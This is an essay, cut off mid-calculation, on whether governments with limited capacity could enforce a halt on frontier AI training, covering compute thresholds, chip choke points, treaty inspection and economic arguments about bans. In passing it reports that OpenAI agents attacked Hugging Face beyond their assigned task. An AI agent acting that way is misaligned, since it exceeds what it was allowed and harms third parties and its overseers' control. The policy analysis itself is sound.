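# Can a government with limited state capacity halt frontier AI development?

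## What a halt would ask of a government

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Many researchers and campaigners, and lately some heads of those companies, think the work is moving faster than anyone can make it safe. Some of them want governments to halt it by law.

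A common objection is that a legal halt to frontier AI development would fail even if it were a good idea, because governments write rules slowly, lose engineers to better-paid jobs and yield to lobbying. Whether the objection holds depends on what a halt would require, which depends on how companies build these systems.

### Training, compute and thresholds

A halt is a legally binding stop on training AI systems more capable than a set level. In training, software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a vast body of data or score well on chosen tasks. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Inference on existing models could continue under a halt, so people could keep using the chatbots they already have.

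Training and inference both take compute, the amount of calculation a job needs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists, so lawmakers tend to write rules about compute. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which the law forbids a run or requires permission for it. American legislators have so far used such thresholds to impose lighter duties. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes two bills, one in Utah and one in the US House of Representatives, that set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The Utah bill would have required developers above the threshold to publish safety plans and report incidents, without restricting what they could train.

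Some arithmetic gives a feel for that number. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large training run typically gets something like 40% of the peak out of it. One chip working alone would therefore need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times 10^{14}} = 2.5\times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds},$$

or nearly 8,000 years. With 25,000 chips the job takes about four months, and with 100,000 about one. (Newer chips are several times faster, which still leaves thousands of them. To compare mixed fleets, analysts convert everything to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity.) Chips in such quantities fill large buildings and draw tens of megawatts of power. They also come through a supply chain with choke points, steps that only a few firms in the world can perform.

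Compute looks like the natural thing for a government with few experts to regulate. If the government bans the use of compute above a fixed amount, an inspector can identify a breach without judging whether the model is dangerous. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) counts AI development's dependence on large amounts of compute as a significant source of leverage. He also says the main weakness is that algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that lower the compute needed for a given capability, is much harder to monitor than chips. As that progress continues, any compute that escapes the rule can produce more capable models.

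### Halting, pausing, licensing and pacing

People who say they want to "slow AI down" may have quite different laws in mind, and the laws make different demands on officials.

A halt requires officials who can find large training runs and stop them. A temporary pause requires the same officials, plus some rule for when it ends. Under strict control, the government seldom permits training above the threshold, but it must decide when to do so. That takes people who can examine a planned system and judge whether it is safe, a question on which the best-paid researchers in the field disagree. Carlsmith calls the plain stop "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps "green-lighting". He expects green-lighting to be harder to design, especially between countries, since a joint body could hardly evaluate a model without its members sharing algorithms and other secrets. A halt may therefore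 be the simplest of the three to administer, even though it is the most drastic. But Carlsmith also points out that unless a red light holds everywhere for a long time, questions about green-lighting soon become urgent.

Pacing would require less of a government than a halt would. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on risk can keep up. He is not calling for an outright halt (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the access of an employee. Companies in democracies would then adopt common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the last step would be to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies can do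 much of this themselves, though Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

The argument about weak governments mainly concerns halts and strict control. Pacing is relevant because the industry's own leaders now ask for it, and because a government that could not control the pace of development presumably could not halt it either.

### State capacity

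State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann drew a standard distinction between despotic power, the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with anyone, and infrastructural power, the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A ruler can have a lot of one and little of the other. In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson treated capacity as something governments invest in before they need it, as firms invest in equipment. If they are right, a government can't create capacity as soon as it needs it.

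For a halt on AI training, the general notion breaks down into fairly concrete parts.

A halt would require, among other things, staff and expertise. The US federal body closest to the job is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. The law firm WilmerHale notes in a client briefing, *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), that the government has renamed the centre twice, and predicts that lawmakers will ask how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

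A government would also need to know who is training what, because a compute threshold is of little use without that information. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and argues for slowing the race, says Congress should make company staff answer questions under oath, including which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now and with how much compute. An agency enforcing a halt would need companies to report this routinely.

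A government would also need legal authority. In June 2026 the White House banned two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the administration had to use export-control law because the United States has no AI-specific safety law. The ban is also an example of coercion, which political scientists define as the ability to make unwilling people comply. But it involved finished models from one well-known company, and stopping a firm from training models in secret would be a different task.

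Finally, a government would need to keep the policy going through elections, lawsuits and lobbying. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023 and that President Trump rescinded it soon after he returned to office. A halt that lasted only until the next inauguration might give safety researchers some time, but advocates of a halt usually want a longer one.

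"Limited state capacity" can describe very different governments. The United States government has enormous coercive power but few AI specialists and almost no law specific to AI. A small country might have an honest, competent ministry but no data centres to inspect.

### Capacity and will

A government may fail to halt AI development because it is unwilling or because it is unable. Nothing happens in either case, so the two look alike from outside, and much commentary on Washington conflates them. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) called the industry's warnings a fresh test of the federal government's "willingness and ability", which are separate things to test.

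In Trump's case the obstacle is a lack of political will. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he has called the fears of the AI companies a hoax. Yet his administration switched off two leading models in June when it saw a security problem. In Utah, a Republican legislator's AI safety bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". The bill died in the state Senate, so Utah's ability to enforce it was never tested. The absence of federal AI law is therefore rather weak evidence about what the state could do, though it is good evidence about what politicians want.

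Political will and state capacity affect each other. Politicians who do not want a policy will not pay for the staff to run it, and politicians who expect a policy to fail are slower to want it. But will can change much faster than capacity. Wiblin thinks another shocking incident could make willingness to act 10 or 100 times greater, perhaps within days, and he urges people to draft legislation now for that moment. The number of trained inspectors does not grow that fast. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. The question about weak states has practical weight when political will rises suddenly in a government with very little capacity.

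Someone can want a government to be able to halt AI development without wanting it to do so yet. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes." He thinks there is a strong case for having the option to restrain development if better evidence of danger appears, but he is much less sure about particular schemes for using it.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, or another narrow interest, instead of the public. Government failure is the wider category, in which the state tries to fix a problem and fails to improve it or makes it worse, whether through capture, ignorance, bad incentives or incompetence. David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that Amodei's call looked like regulatory capture, an attempt by an established company to hold back newer rivals with rules. Trump complained that no industry's leaders ever ask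 for regulation that would bankrupt them. These two suspicions are hard to reconcile, because rules that bankrupted Anthropic would not protect it from rivals.

### Who has called for a halt, and where Washington stands

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the broadest public call for a prohibition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the statement. In September 2026 the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) also argued for a prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments to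 act before another incident shows the danger.

Amodei's first essay had appeared eleven days earlier. He gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face that went beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could be capable of causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that even an extra year or two spent making models safe could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, dismissed the risks as overblown. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei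 offers them as a minimum, but calls the standard of care Anthropic holds up to the industry "woefully inadequate".

The names of American federal bodies can now mislead readers. Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reports that on 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so a body with those words in its name deals with ordinary AI policy. One example is the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members met on 3 December with six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies' commitments, none of which limits training: an internal team and an external auditor to monitor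 model safety by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that consensus on federal AI rules was almost unimaginable that year. In November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress will change hands on 3 January 2027, when the new members take their seats (AP, 2026, *Democratic sweep of Congress ushers in a new era*).

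It is unclear how much this vote was about AI. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* attributes the result to the war with Iran and the cost of living. Wiblin, who has every reason to rank AI higher, puts it fourth or fifth. But he also cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly.

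Trump can still veto legislation. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes, which Wiblin thinks is feasible. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. He doubts a strong bill would get those votes today. He suggests ways around this, including holding hearings and attaching CAISI funding to bills the president can hardly refuse, such as the defence budget.

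The bills under discussion are much milder than a halt. House Republicans hope to pass one of theirs before the new Congress sits, and Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that it would give the testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, the House bill with the 10^26 threshold, to add audits and disclosure where AI systems help to build new models. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. At the end of 2026, a binding stop on training has no apparent way to become law in Washington, and the debate about one is mostly about what a government should do, or be ready to do, if the politics change.

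Views on whether a government with limited state capacity can halt frontier AI development fall into roughly five camps. Some hold that even a weak state could stop frontier training, because it requires many chips from only a few suppliers. Others expect some forbidden development to continue but still want a halt, because they think a partial stop is better than none when the risk is extreme. Their critics answer that a badly enforced halt adds danger by moving the work to other countries, secret projects or less careful developers. A fourth group worries that an effective halt would give the government a large power that companies could capture and officials could misuse. The fifth wants the staff, monitoring and laws in place before any government is asked to halt development.

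## The case that even a limited state could stop frontier training

People who think a weak state could halt frontier training expect the job to be more like closing a road than collecting taxes, so a government that collects taxes badly may still be able to do it. A complete ban needs fewer skilled officials than a permit system, and those officials would have few places to look because frontier training runs are rare, large and expensive.

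### Bans, taxes and weak enforcers

Economists generally prefer taxes to bans for reducing harmful activity, because a tax lets people continue if the activity is worth more to them than the harm it does. Governments ban things anyway. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001), the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer attributed this to the cost of enforcement. It often costs officials less to detect a breach of a quantity limit, such as a ban, than to detect an unpaid tax. A ban may therefore do more good than a tax, even if the tax would be better if enforcement were free.

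One of their examples is the sale of liquor on Sundays. If a city taxes Sunday sales, a shopkeeper can record them as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through the books to prove it. A ban is easier to enforce because the inspector only has to drive past the shop. Neighbours can also spot violations and complain to the police, which matters a lot where there are few inspectors.

Their model is short. An enforcer gains $A$ from proving a violation and pays $c$ to prove it in court. Discovering an unpaid tax costs a further $K$, while discovering a breach of the ban costs nothing. The enforcer will therefore pursue tax evaders only if $A > K + c$, but will pursue people who break the ban whenever $A > c$. If

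$$c < A < K + c,$$

the ban is the only rule that anyone bothers to enforce. Weak governments are likely to be in this range. Their inspectors gain little from a successful case, which makes $A$ small, and they have few auditors, which makes $K$ large. (A very weak government may have $A$ below $c$, and then neither rule works.)

Licensing frontier training resembles the tax. Officials would have to understand the model a company is building to check whether it has kept to its licence, so $K$ is enormous. A flat ban above a compute threshold looks much easier to police. Shleifer and two colleagues recommended simple rules of this kind for Russia in the 1990s, for much the same reason.

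I would not carry the model over to AI without checking its assumptions, and neither should anyone else who wants a halt.

In this model, the ban beats having no rule only because Glaeser and Shleifer assume the unregulated industry does more harm than good. Most of the disagreement about frontier AI is over whether that is true of it. The model can help with choosing how to restrict training once someone has decided to do so, but it gives no reason to restrict it.

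The model also assumes that officials can discover a breach of the ban without effort. Anyone in the street can see that a liquor shop is open. A data centre is just as visible, but nobody outside can tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions with an old one. A limit on training compute is therefore not yet a bright-line rule, one whose breach an official can see without expert judgment. To make it one, a government would have to base the limit on something its officials can see, most obviously the chips.

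A government could also let victims sue after an accident. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), Glaeser and Shleifer argue that rich companies can subvert both lawsuits and regulation through bribery, intimidation or delay. But a lawsuit threatens a company with a rare, very large payment, so the company will spend heavily to escape it. The working-paper version (2001) describes an 1866 case in which a New York court held a railroad liable for only the nearest of the houses its fire had burned, partly because no private fortune could have covered the rest. An AI developer that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be in a similar position. A compute limit applies before an accident and does not depend on anyone's ability to pay.

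But Glaeser and Shleifer's theory also implies that in very weak states, where companies can easily corrupt or frighten officials, the best policy may be no rules at all, since companies will subvert whatever rules exist. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* makes the broader objection that regulators can be subverted just as courts can, so neither is always preferable. A halt would also cost AI companies far more than an ordinary safety rule, so they would have more reason to fight it. A bright-line rule helps somewhat, because an inspector's superiors can check whether the inspector enforced it.

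### From the lithography machine to the data centre

An AI chip passes through very few companies before it reaches a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) trace this supply chain in *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival.

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce it. Each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would be hard to buy one secretly.

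The next step is fabrication, in which a factory builds up the processor layer by layer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of advanced processor production at around 90%. They think only two or three plants at the time could run the process used to make most AI chips.

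The processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory in a single unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield.

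The supply chain widens after the chips are packaged. Several server manufacturers build them into racks, and distributors sell the racks to cloud companies, universities, governments and start-ups. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. That estimate covers data centres of every kind, including many with few or no AI chips.

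A government with authority over any of the manufacturing steps could cut off most of the supply of new chips by giving orders to one to three firms, which takes very little administrative skill. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete stop to production as the fallback if tracking fails, and consider it feasible because there are so few plants. This leverage may shrink because China is building its own supply chain, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

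But a choke point only helps a government that can influence it. ASML answers to the Dutch government, and TSMC's main plants are in Taiwan, so the US government would need several other governments to cooperate, or enough leverage to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that a weak state would find hardest.

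Then there are the chips that have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide:

| Owner | Chips |
| --- | --- |
| Companies that Epoch AI could identify as owners | 15.7 million |
| Owners in China, as a group | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown | 3.36 million |

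A government that knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI has identified buildings that house about 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites.

If each of these chips performed a modest $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, together they would perform $10^{26}$ operations in about three and a half hours. Nobody could link them all into one training run, but if a government stopped all chip production tomorrow, companies would still have plenty of hardware for training frontier models. Controlling the factories limits how fast the stock grows, but a halt also requires controlling the chips already in data centres.

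### What MIRI's agreement would have officials do

Scher and colleagues work on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. They have drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead, but each government would do much of the work on its own territory. The draft is detailed enough to show which tasks need experts.

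| Task | What officials would do | Expertise needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training limit | Prohibit runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Little to state the rule, much to choose and revise the number |
| Consolidation | Register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared site | Little for large sites, skilled detective work for small ones |
| Production tracking | Follow new chips from the factory to a declared site | Moderate, at a small number of plants |
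| Inspection | Check that chips in declared sites are not training forbidden models | Much, unless the chips are off |
| Approval of medium-sized runs | Review code and data for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | Much |
| Research controls | Decide which research is forbidden and interview researchers | Much |

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents does the work that the compute threshold cannot do alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues assume low-precision arithmetic, which gives roughly $10^{15}$ useful operations a second per chip. Sixteen chips would then need

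$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times10^{15}} \approx 6.3\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or two years, to reach the forbidden level. An official who finds a larger cluster outside a declared site has found a violation, whatever the chips are computing. This is the AI equivalent of the open liquor shop. It requires someone to count chips and read serial numbers, and no knowledge of machine learning.

Consolidating AI chips would mostly require police work and record-keeping. Governments would order owners to report their clusters, compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records, and question the technicians who build data centres. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their register of chips at least every 90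 days, and anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval.

Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000, and by day 100 for those above 100. They allow two years for the smallest covered clusters, which seems inconsistent with the draft treaty's 120-day deadline for governments to locate and consolidate all of them. The schedule also depends on authorities having tracked every cluster above 1,000 before the agreement takes effect. An unprepared government could hardly meet the first deadlines.

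Inspection is a serious problem for the case that a weak state could stop frontier training. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the operator's declared work. Software or hardware on the chips might one day automate much of this, but Scher and colleagues think a version good enough to withstand a capable state would take two to five more years to develop.

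Their draft has a cruder remedy for the meantime. The operator must turn off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Koopmanschap and Barten also count on complete shutdown as the last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Almost anyone can check that a data centre is off. But turning it off also stops people using the existing models that run there, which a halt is supposed to allow. A government that can check less has to forbid more harmless activity. Glaeser and Shleifer's Sunday ban has the same defect, since it stops some sales that do more good than harm, but shutting down a large part of the cloud would do far more damage. Public support for the halt would probably suffer.

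Approving medium-sized runs takes even more skill. A developer would have to hand over its training code and give officials access to its data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. They would also check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. A weak government could drop this layer and leave smaller runs alone, but it would then lose a way of noticing that those runs had become more capable. It should also grant few exemptions. The draft allows them for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine, and each one requires somebody to judge whether a supposedly narrow system really is narrow.

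A government can keep some of the expertise it needs in one office. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a similar "pause button" based on compute. They prefer compute to tests of dangerous capabilities because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and they reject measures such as memory speed as too complicated for a clear trigger. The compute threshold would need regular revision as training methods improve, and they suggest that a panel of experts revise it. A government might be able to recruit one good panel even if it could not put an expert in every data centre. They do not claim that any government is ready to run the whole system.

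Research controls are the hardest part of MIRI's agreement to reconcile with a simple ban. MIRI's team includes them because better algorithms would otherwise make the compute limit steadily less effective. Officials would need to decide whether a new technique brings general AI closer to superintelligence or merely improves, say, medical diagnosis, and no clear line separates the two. It is therefore much more plausible that a limited state could enforce a limit on chips and training runs than that it could enforce the whole agreement.

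### How high to set the limit

"Rare, large and costly" describes training runs at some proposed limits better than at others. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict limits, ranging from MIRI's $10^{24}$ FLOP to $10^{27}$ FLOP. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP takes 100,000 H100s nearly four months. At their 2025 price, those chips would cost about $3 billion. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes only 100 H100s the same time, and those would cost about $3 million, which thousands of companies and universities could afford.

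MIRI's team chose the lower limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a low limit leaves some margin for better algorithms. Their limit is below the roughly $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A high limit would be far easier for a state with few inspectors to enforce, but it would permit more capable systems.

### An illustration: inspectors for 100 sites

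Suppose a country has 100 large AI data centres and wants two inspectors present in each one at all hours. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,750 of them after holidays, illness and training. The country would need

$$100 \times 2 \times \frac{8{,}760}{1{,}750} \approx 1{,}000\ \text{inspectors}.$$

Supervisors, analysts and lawyers might bring the inspectorate's total staff to 1,500. That is about half the size of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power and employed somewhat under 3,000 people in the mid-2020s. At $200,000 per employee, including overheads, the inspectorate would cost $300 million a year, three times what the House Republicans' bill would give the federal testing centre.

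The AI inspectorate could cover the same 100 sites with only 200 inspectors if it stationed two at each site and relied on cameras and seals at night. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial plant.

This calculation depends most on the number of sites. One hundred sites with 100,000 chips each would hold ten million chips, about half of the world total, so the illustration leaves out many smaller buildings. With 1,325 sites, the top of the 2023 range for data centres above 10 megawatts, round-the-clock presence would take more than 13,000 inspectors, over four times the nuclear regulator's entire staff. A compute limit low enough to cover smaller clusters would require even more inspectors.

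Most of these inspectors would count chips, check seals and watch deliveries, which a government can train people to do in months. They could not tell a disguised training run from ordinary inference. The inspectorate would need a smaller group of specialists for that, and it would have to recruit them from the same pool that the inspected companies hire from.

### Existing chips with unknown owners

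The main objection to this argument is that controlling the factories does nothing about the chips that have already left them. Koopmanschap and Barten say hundreds of thousands to millions of existing chips have no known owner, and guess that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A million H100s would fill a hundred clusters of 10,000, each of which could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about four months. Clusters much smaller than 10,000 chips are hard to find from the air. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that whether verification works will depend more on the search for hidden chips than on tracking new ones.

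I think Scher and colleagues are right to reject the argument that manufacturers produce new chips so quickly that the old ones will soon hardly matter.

A hidden cluster big enough for a forbidden training run is just as dangerous after monitored data centres elsewhere have grown.

Epoch AI counts chips as "unknown" when it cannot place them using public information. Some of these chips must belong to ordinary companies and laboratories that would register them if the law required it. A government can also demand sales records, question distributors under oath and search buildings, none of which Epoch can do. Anyone who still wanted to train a frontier model in secret would have to gather thousands of scattered chips, connect and power them, and hire from a small pool of experts, any of whom could report the project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000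 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier work.

The hidden stock would also stop growing if governments could successfully track new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. The stock would also shrink, because AI chips typically last a few years, though determined owners could probably keep old chips running longer.

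This reply is fairly convincing for a halt within the United States. The frontier companies are well known, their data centres are enormous and well publicised, and they would struggle to hide continued training from their investors and thousands of employees. The reply is much less convincing when a foreign government hides the chips, because that government also controls the sales records, the police and the power company.

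## The case that weak control beats none when the risk is extreme

Many people who want a halt expect a government with few inspectors to miss some banned training. They want the halt anyway because they think frontier AI could kill or permanently disempower everyone. If they are right, a law that removes part of the danger may be worth having even if the government enforces it badly.

### What the argument assumes

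The argument depends first on the size of the loss. Governments usually learn how to regulate a product from the harm it does. They withdrew the sedative thalidomide after it had injured thousands of babies, and then wrote stricter drug laws. In *Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution debate about banning superintelligence, Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, cited thalidomide as a reason to test AI before release. He said it would be too late to regulate a superintelligent system once it had taken over the world.

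An incomplete halt also has to make that loss less likely, which it could do by stopping some dangerous projects or by giving safety researchers more time before anybody finishes one. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies disclose more, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

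Finally, weak control beats none only if clumsy regulation does limited harm. A guest on Tom Reed's podcast argues that a halt need not stop economic growth, because society could spend years learning to use existing models better. Dean Ball, who opposed Tegmark in the debate and was the main writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects more harm. He said he would not be particularly worried if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support such a law. He fears that a real regulator would also weigh jobs and other interests, and would block useful systems.

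In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also suggests that a temporary moratorium could become permanent. Each time the end date arrived, the people in charge might decide "not today", and the harm from the halt would keep growing for as long as they put off lifting it.

### Carlsmith on limited restraint

In March 2026, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued that even limited or temporary success in restraining AI could make a significant positive difference. He starts from the premise that safety research takes time, even if AI systems end up doing most of it. Some people oppose slowing down while admitting that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by doing so. Carlsmith thinks they are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

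He expects the first few years of extra time to be the most valuable, because researchers can begin with the easiest safety work. He also guesses that a large coalition of countries could use compute controls to keep anyone from building world-ending systems for at least a few years. If he is right on both points, a halt that fails after five years might still have provided the most valuable extra time.

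Bostrom also favours a short pause in many of his scenarios, but later in development. He expects safety research to go fastest once companies have a system that is ready to become superintelligent and can test it before releasing it widely. The most productive period for this research might last only weeks or months. In some scenarios he favours speeding up development beforehand to reach that point sooner. On this view, a weak government that halts training too early could use up its political support before a pause does the most good.

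Restraint in one country may also affect what other countries do. Carlsmith gives an invented example with two rivals, A and B. If A builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if B does, it is 60%. If neither races, it is 10%. When B is racing, A has a reason to race too, since it thinks its own system would be safer. But when B holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and a government that believed those numbers might well decide not to race.

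Game theorists call this a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. It is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith admits that this breaks down if one government does not believe in the danger. Trump does not appear to believe in it, so for now the example is better evidence of what governments could agree on than of what they will do.

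Carlsmith has serious reservations about restraint in practice. He worries most that an international regime would concentrate power, and that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. He also worries that a badly designed attempt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He is more optimistic about regulation within one country, though still "fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense". He disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to drop technical work to campaign for a ban.

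He also concedes that the available kinds of restraint may do more harm than good even while AI poses a substantial risk. An extreme risk would therefore not be enough for him to decide whether to support a particular halt. He would also want to know how much of the risk it would remove and what other effects it would have.

### Real governments and real markets

People on both sides of this debate tend to compare the real version of the option they dislike with an ideal version of the one they prefer. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach". According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he accused the economist Kenneth Arrow of taking this approach by measuring real markets against an ideal. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other.

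The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) opens by naming three fallacies behind the habit. People see a fault in the market and assume the alternative must be better ("the grass is always greener"). They forget that the alternative has its own costs (the "free lunch"). They also assume people would behave better under the new arrangement ("the people could be different").

An advocate of a halt can easily make all three errors. They may be tempted to compare real AI companies, which race each other and make mistakes, with an imagined agency of honest experts whom the government can't afford to hire.

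Opponents of a halt also idealise the alternatives. Some reject a halt because it would leak, which compares it with a perfect halt rather than with the actual alternative, an industry racing with no halt at all. Others idealise the industry. Ball said he suspected that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google would not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government, and would probably call the government instead. Tegmark agreed that they would not do it knowingly, but replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold the drug if they had known what it did. A company can also cause harm without deciding to release anything dangerous, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack.

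Demsetz himself may have taken the nirvana approach. Cole (2013) argues in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Demsetz's 1967 article on the origins of private property is a perfect example of it, because Demsetz claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one.

Even when comparing real institutions, supporters of a partial halt cannot assume that half of a good policy will do some of the good. As the encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* explains, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, it is in general no longer best to meet the others.

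A standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. The monopolist charges too much and sells too little, which hurts customers but also limits pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly and does nothing about pollution, prices fall, output rises and the air gets dirtier. People may end up worse off even though the government has fixed a real problem. Something similar could happen with AI if a halt stopped the most careful companies and left the lead to careless ones.

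Second-best theory doesn't imply that partial fixes usually fail. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, says that the effect of any one policy change on welfare varies with context. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article from the *Cato Journal*, is much harsher and dismisses the theory as suitable only for blackboard demonstrations. The criticism has some force, because judging whether a particular halt would do more good than harm takes at least rough numbers, which the theory doesn't provide.

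### A simple model

Let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe if governments do nothing. A halt stops a share $s$ of the dangerous development, so $1-s$ is the leakage, the share that continues. The work that continues may become more dangerous, for example because it moves to less careful developers, and $b$ is the proportional increase in its danger. The government's new power may also create a risk $d$ of its own, for instance if officials use it to seize control of the state. The total risk under the halt is then

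$$R = p(1-s)(1+b)+d.$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. A rather weak government stops 60% of dangerous development, the rest becomes 50% more dangerous, and the new power adds a risk of 1%. The total is

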